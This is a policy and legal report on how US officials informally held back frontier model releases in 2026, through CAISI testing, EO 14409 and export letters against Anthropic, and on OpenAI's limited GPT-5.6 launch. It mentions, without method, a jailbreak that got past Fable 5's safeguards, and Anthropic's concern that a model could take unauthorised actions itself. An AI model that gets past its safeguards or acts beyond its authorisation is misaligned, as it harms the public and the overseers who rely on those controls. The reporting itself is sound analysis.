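# When informal government safety findings become de facto mandates on frontier model release

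## Who tests frontier models and what force their findings have in law

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer may let a government body test whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily users could get around its safeguards. In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department; Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). No federal statute requires a developer to submit a model to CAISI or act on its findings. Yet in 2026, US officials delayed or narrowed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, in part through a request alone. A finding or request is a de facto mandate if the law lets a developer refuse it but the developer cannot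 do so in practice. How far American law restrains officials who create such mandates is unsettled, and depends largely on exactly what they said and under what authority.

Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), and a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 does the same. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations. Computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do. The federal government instead sorts models by their measured skill at cyber operations, using a classified threshold, under an executive order of June 2026.

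Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, described this practice in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 5, 2026. Experts from other agencies can join through a task force called TRAINS, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

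The results are measurements and comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators judged its general capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The key findings include no view on whether Z.ai should have released the model.

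### Findings, recommendations, requests and orders

That restraint separates a finding from the other things an official might send a developer. A safety finding is a conclusion about what the model can do, how someone might misuse it, or how well its safeguards hold. A recommendation adds advice, such as to repair a particular safeguard. In a request, an official asks the developer to take a specific action. A release request is a request to delay, stage or narrow a release. An order requires the action under a legal power, and a developer that disobeys it risks a penalty.

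Only the order is legally binding, though the others can lead to one where a legislature has provided for that. American car safety works this way, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Government researchers crash cars, then analyse and publish the data, and the government then sets national standards. CAISI tests AI models but has no power to set standards for them.

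In practice, a single telephone call can contain a finding, advice and a request, and the official on the line may also have the power to issue an order. The Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI, which has no power to bind anyone, and the officials who decide which exports need a licence. On June 12, 2026, the department used its power to require export licences against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone.

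### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The institute grew out of an executive order issued that year (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and it continued after President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new emphasis. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and Lutnick said of the old regime, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026).

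In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). Nearly all the relevant events took place under the older name, CAISI.

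None of these steps required an act of Congress, and Congress has not written the centre's duties into law. They are listed on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly through cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. The page does not list a power to license, delay or stop a release.

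Access to unreleased models depends on the agreements. Early ones with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release but did not provide for making the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said it had renegotiated the older ones to fit Lutnick's directives. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site.

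The centre is small for this work. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, put it at roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024. Published figures for its annual budget differ because some include a loan. The Associated Press used the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer, adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million. Estimates of UK AISI's budget range from almost six to ten times CAISI's. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, judged the $15 million too little for the tasks the administration itself had assigned CAISI, and called for more state capacity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,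 told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop.

Few people dispute the quality of CAISI's staff, but according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally obliged to listen to them. CAISI therefore cannot stop a release that worries its evaluators, or prevent other officials from blocking a release on grounds its evaluators have never examined. It seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before the June shutdown, and by Transformer's account the tests had little influence on the decision. Rasser concludes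 that creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress has solved neither.

### What CAISI publishes and to whom it answers

A body without legal powers can still have influence by publishing its findings, because customers, journalists and legislators can then judge them for themselves. But in June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26 in the *CAISI Letter* (2026). He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings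 help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several entries after June. The Associated Press's report, by November, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The later entries include assessments of three Chinese models, among them the GLM-5.2 report and a joint study with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The centre has also published guidance on responding to incidents and a draft on measuring how much a model helps a would-be attacker. None of these entries evaluates an American model, so the public cannot read what government evaluators think of the models whose release American officials have tried to influence.

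The centre's independence from the White House has also come into doubt. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

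All of this rests on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings or that officials could tone them down to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain attention and money from being close to the president. If evaluators answer to the same people who call developers about a release, developers have more reason to treat a finding as the start of a demand, which bears on the legal questions.

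### Executive Order 14409

The formal basis for federal involvement before a model's release is Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026 and the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computer systems, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and CAISI is not named.

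The benchmark tests how well a model performs advanced cyber operations. Officials use it to set a threshold, and the Director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Only cyber skill matters, so on the text of the order, a model that was dangerous solely for its knowledge of pathogens would not be covered. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists criticised having the NSA Director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error.

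Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model is above it. The framework therefore begins with the developer asking the government while the model is still under development. If the government says the model is above the threshold, the developer may give it access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that may use a model before its general release, such as a utility that wants to find security flaws in its own software first. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

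The 30 days run before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public, as Latham & Watkins pointed out. A model could spend 30 days with the government and then a further period with the partners, which the order does not limit, before anyone else could use it. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

No provision covers what happens if the government dislikes what it finds. Section 3 gives officials no power to extend the window, attach conditions or refuse a release. Section 3(c) expressly provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance [official approval before release], or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may also skip the process altogether, and the Congressional Research Service therefore warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

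Section 3(c) of EO 14409 gives developers limited protection. It governs how to read section 3, so officials cannot cite that section as authority for a licensing scheme. But section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department invoked its export-control powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Section 3(c) also does not stop an official from asking a developer to wait, because a request is not a mandatory requirement. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose 30 days had stretched to 50 could not sue for breach of the order and would have to base its claim on a statute or the Constitution. The agencies completed the framework in August 2026, and its text remains secret.

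### The legal questions

A developer in that position might argue that it was coerced. Under the First Amendment, officials may try to persuade a private party not to publish something, but they may not use threats to suppress its speech. Such informal pressure is called jawboning, and courts have to decide when it has crossed from persuasion into threat. For AI, it is also unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech.

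The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies make rules and when courts may review their actions. Courts normally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that ends the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A finding that binds no one seems to fail the second requirement, however large its commercial effect.

Finally, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to respond. A company that postponed a launch after a call from an official may have received none of these. But it must first show that the government deprived it of liberty or property, and the official can reply that the company agreed to wait.

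## How government concerns held back model releases in 2026

In June 2026 US officials restricted models from two companies within two weeks. They asked Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. When it did not, the Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement that led the company to shut both down for every customer. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model at the government's request, and no order followed. In November Anthropic postponed another release on its own initiative. The cases differ in who identified the danger, who chose the remedy and what was legally binding.

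| Episode | Who made the finding | Who decided on the remedy | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Amazon researchers, with a reported NSA review | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at Trump's direction | The licence requirement |
| Continued hold on Fable 5 until June 30 | CAISI and the NSA, according to an unnamed official | Lutnick, after other agency heads agreed | The same licence requirement |
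| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | No published finding; a source cited "Mythos-like" capability | Two White House offices made the request and OpenAI agreed | Nothing that either side has disclosed |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, announced November 30 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nothing |

### Before the shutdown

Officials already had some influence over who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In April the company gave Mythos, an earlier model with exceptional hacking skills, to 12 technology and financial firms so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. It then added about 40 software companies, in consultation with security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that as this programme, called Glasswing, expanded abroad, Anthropic sent the government a list of 111 organisations, which the administration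 approved. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China.

A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The White House said officials had threatened export controls over foreign access to Mythos a couple of weeks before they used them, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). By these accounts, Anthropic had met one informal demand and heard one threat before it released anything in June.

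On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

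A source close to Anthropic said the company had also told the government several times when it planned to release Fable, and that the government did not object (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That silence may have hidden a disagreement, since the NSA was already pressing the administration for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan relay.

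### The letter of June 12

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the shutdown. Its researchers reported a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

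It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests entirely on its own initiative. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) noted that one of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, officials helped produce the evidence they then acted on.

The White House checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed it had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). On June 12 officials urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". An Anthropic source described a more abrupt demand to Axios, saying the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models because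 of a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

At Trump's direction, Lutnick then warned Amodei that a letter was coming, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and was an "is-informed" letter, a non-public notice that one company now needs a licence for a stated export. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

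The licence requirement applied to foreign users, so on paper American customers could have kept using both models, but Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete withdrawal. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The requirement thus achieved what officials had first asked Anthropic to do voluntarily.

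Officials have given several reasons for the restriction that imply different conditions for ending it. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

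*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this with the company. Anthropic could repair a safeguard but could not change the state of the government's own defences.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

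The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources added that the government had made clear beforehand that Fable would be the first test case for EO 14409. The official also said Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

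Sacks gave the harsher account on the record, writing that Amodei had refused to either fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in an interview quoted by the privacy association IAPP.

Anthropic called the affair a "misunderstanding". In its statement that night, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

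Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to remove the models and that it had not done so when the letter arrived. They disagree about whether Anthropic refused to repair the safeguard or was still asking what it needed to repair. The answer depends on phone calls that have no public record, and most people who have described them did so anonymously. Even by the administration's account, only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter.

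Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that these models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report on the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem.

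If they are right, withdrawing Fable did little to limit attackers, who could find similar help elsewhere. An administration official answered that the other models on the market did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model because it could expose greater capabilities. Anthropic replied that the reported technique had exposed none of those capabilities. The government has published no test results showing otherwise.

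### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic technical staff had reached Washington by June 14, and by June 16 the talks were at an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The talks then resumed and drew in the Commerce and Treasury departments, the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient, the US official told Axios, and the company made further changes.

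The result was a new classifier. By Anthropic's measurements, it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a partial return. His letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter. Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

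Somewhat surprisingly, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. It was evidently quicker to choose who could use a model than to agree on safeguards that would make it fit for everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

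The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. In its letter, his department based the decision partly on Anthropic's promises, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department could require licences again if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

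Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments the same day:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded access before broad release, both to the models and to their safeguards.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.
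- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of Anthropic's commitments continued work it was already doing with CAISI. But EO 14409 leaves early access optional, and Anthropic made its commitments while the Commerce Department was deciding whether to let it sell its best models. A possible export restriction now backs at least the commitments in the department's letter. Anthropic still asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

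### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 13 an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next to do so. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

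The request that OpenAI limit its next model release came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The source said the government had intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman told his staff about the request the same day, in a question-and-answer session reported by The Information.

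OpenAI was less concerned and judged that Sol, the strongest of the three versions of GPT-5.6, fell short of the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The government published no finding that could be compared with OpenAI's assessment.

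The preview began on June 26, and accounts differ on how much control officials had over who took part. Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. It is unclear from these accounts whether officials could veto a customer or only comment.

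Nobody has reported an order, a licence requirement or a threat made directly to OpenAI over this launch. The company presented its decision as voluntary and said it saw a short preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also objected that the process kept its best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders, and said the process should not become the long-term default. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a post on X in which Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning open access that day. By his account, the request delayed access for most customers by 13 days.

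More testing and meetings followed, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source confirmed that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch, Axios reported the next day in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI announced the launch late on July 7 and released all three versions on July 9.

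A White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". As a statement of law, this is consistent with EO 14409, but it is less consistent with what Altman told his staff or with Lutnick's wish for agencies to have approved the model. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for approval, but it waited until approval had reportedly been given.

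### How much CAISI's tests mattered

No public evidence shows that a finding by CAISI or UK AISI started any of these delays. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before June 9 and raised no objection to the launch. CAISI's tests shortly before the shutdown reportedly had little influence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave CAISI's work more weight when he testified to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the June letter, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the decision to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments. He did not describe any particular CAISI result. The letter did not go through an interagency review, and Kessler said it did not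 need one.

His testimony leaves open whether officials had a CAISI assessment before they sent the letter. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the letter. The NSA's review of Amazon's findings is the only government assessment clearly reported to have come before the decision.

CAISI's influence is clearest in the second half of June, when it and the NSA reportedly rejected Anthropic's first changes. That technical judgement apparently kept Fable off the market for longer. But the delay depended on legal controls already in force, since Anthropic could not relaunch Fable for everyone until Lutnick lifted them. The evidence is also thin, as it comes from one unnamed official. Anthropic gave a more flattering account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the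 new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Evaluators could have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted a particular gap closed. CAISI has published nothing on either set of safeguards that would settle the matter.

Testing held back GPT-5.6 in a different way, because the broad launch waited for evaluators to finish. CAISI ran the additional tests during the preview, and the launch came after them. OpenAI had said that the government supported a wider release soon, barring any concerns in that period, and no adverse finding was reported. If officials ask a developer to hold off until tests are done, a small testing body can slow a release without reaching any adverse conclusion.

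### Later delays and one that Anthropic chose

Both June cases came before the agencies completed the voluntary framework under EO 14409 in August, and OpenAI had described its preview as a stopgap until the framework was ready. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how officials behave now that an agreed process exists. Outsiders would find it hard to detect later requests, because the framework's text is secret and a developer can postpone a launch it has never announced.

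The best-documented delay of the autumn was Anthropic's. On November 30, Amodei wrote that the company was holding back its latest model and limiting its use by employees (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He said the classifiers that guard against misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable model, and that without better safeguards it was more likely to help attackers or take unauthorised actions itself. Anthropic gave its researchers six more weeks and said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

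This delay was longer than either company's in June, but Anthropic controlled it. The company had set the standard that its safeguards failed to meet, and it could shorten the delay if the work went well. Customers also knew the reason and roughly when to expect a decision. In June, Anthropic had complained that it could not find out what the government's concern was, and OpenAI's customers knew only that the company hoped for a broad release within weeks.

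A voluntary delay has a weakness too, because the developer judges its own work. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by giving outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models. The government may also influence a developer's choice to delay. CyberScoop's report mentions no official request, but Anthropic had promised in June to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and it had already lost access to one market-leading model over a gap in its safeguards. Amodei wanted other developers to slow down as well, and suggested that Congress could give CAISI the power to decide when a pause in training is warranted.

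## Why developers comply with requests they may refuse

A developer that may lawfully refuse a release request must still consider what officials could do next. On June 12, 2026, officials followed their request to Anthropic with a licence requirement within hours. They can also penalise a refusal through federal contracts, investigations and their say over which organisations use a model first. Congress created most of these powers for other purposes, and it is doubtful whether the export power covers the use of an AI model over the internet. That doubt is of limited help to a developer, because a lawsuit can take months while obeying takes hours.

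### The power to require an export licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It normally does so through public rules that apply to every exporter. BIS can also use an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without first inviting public comment.

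BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to control American sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters often came before broader public restrictions. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The June letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

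*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the Secretary to set "appropriate controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security (GovInfo). It allows interim controls such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly had letters of this kind in mind.

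But the provision applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection calls for a process with a notice and comment period, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* lists an interagency process for emerging technologies among the Act's requirements. The June letter went through no interagency review. Unless the government had already identified models like Fable 5 through the proper process, Anthropic could have argued that the department had skipped a step its interim power depends on.

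The other provision is a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). It lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military-intelligence organisation will benefit. It covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as a group of countries under tighter restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The organisations it lists include the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a company that receives a letter can't count on getting a licence.

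Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The restriction applied equally to a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract and an officer in Russian military intelligence. Commerce could reply that spies can pose as Canadians and that a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. But Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

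### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something that BIS controls. Anthropic's customers send prompts and receive answers over the internet, but they never receive a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to run a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered whether the controlled item might be the weights, the answers or access to the running model.

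The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on the servers, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The Biden administration had put weights under export control in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind.

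Treating the model as controlled technology would be new. The export regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and according to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify that item. The definition does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

An answer from the model might qualify more easily. If Fable wrote working code for a cyberattack, the code could be information necessary to develop or use something BIS already controls. Rozenshtein considered this arguable. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular answers, and that an answer nobody has yet requested is at most something a user could obtain.

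The remaining issue is access, which is what mattered to nearly everyone who lost the models. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS has traditionally understood a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and it explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not enough. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026.

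Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If access lets a rival extract what a model can do, it starts to look like a transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, so it would be odd for the rule to cover access to a model merely because distillation is possible.

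In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under its rules. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to do this. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has. But together with BIS's own past opinions, it makes the department's position look weak for ordinary customers, though the position is stronger for foreign employees who can handle the weights.

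### Why a legally doubtful order can still work

Anthropic had little time to make these arguments. According to HSF Kramer, the 90-minute deadline came with the department's directive rather than the phone call before it, but either way Anthropic had to decide that day. It could obey, or keep serving foreign customers, risk criminal penalties and hope a judge would later agree with it. The export statute also exempts many of the department's decisions from ordinary review under the APA, which made a quick win in court less likely.

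Anthropic negotiated rather than sued. One of its customers, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, filed a lawsuit on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. HSF Kramer concluded that negotiation may get a company faster and better results than litigation. That may be good advice, but if companies follow it, courts will rarely decide what the export power covers, and officials can keep using the same doubtful reading of that power against the next developer.

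In *Governance by Shakedown* (2026), Mark Pollack, a political scientist at Temple University, found the same problem of timing in several of the Trump administration's disputes and called it "Fast Pain, Slow Guardrails". In 2025, for example, Trump issued executive orders against five large law firms, suspending their security clearances and restricting their access to government buildings. Four of the firms sued, won temporary relief within days and later obtained permanent injunctions. The fifth, Paul Weiss, settled within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work. Eight more firms then settled before the administration had formally targeted them. The nine firms that settled promised nearly $1 billion in legal services in total, although every judge who ruled on the orders found them unconstitutional.

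Pollack's cases suggest that a target resists more easily when a court can act within days. The law firms that sued could keep working while their lawsuits continued, but 18 trade partners had already made deals by the time the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the administration had used as leverage.

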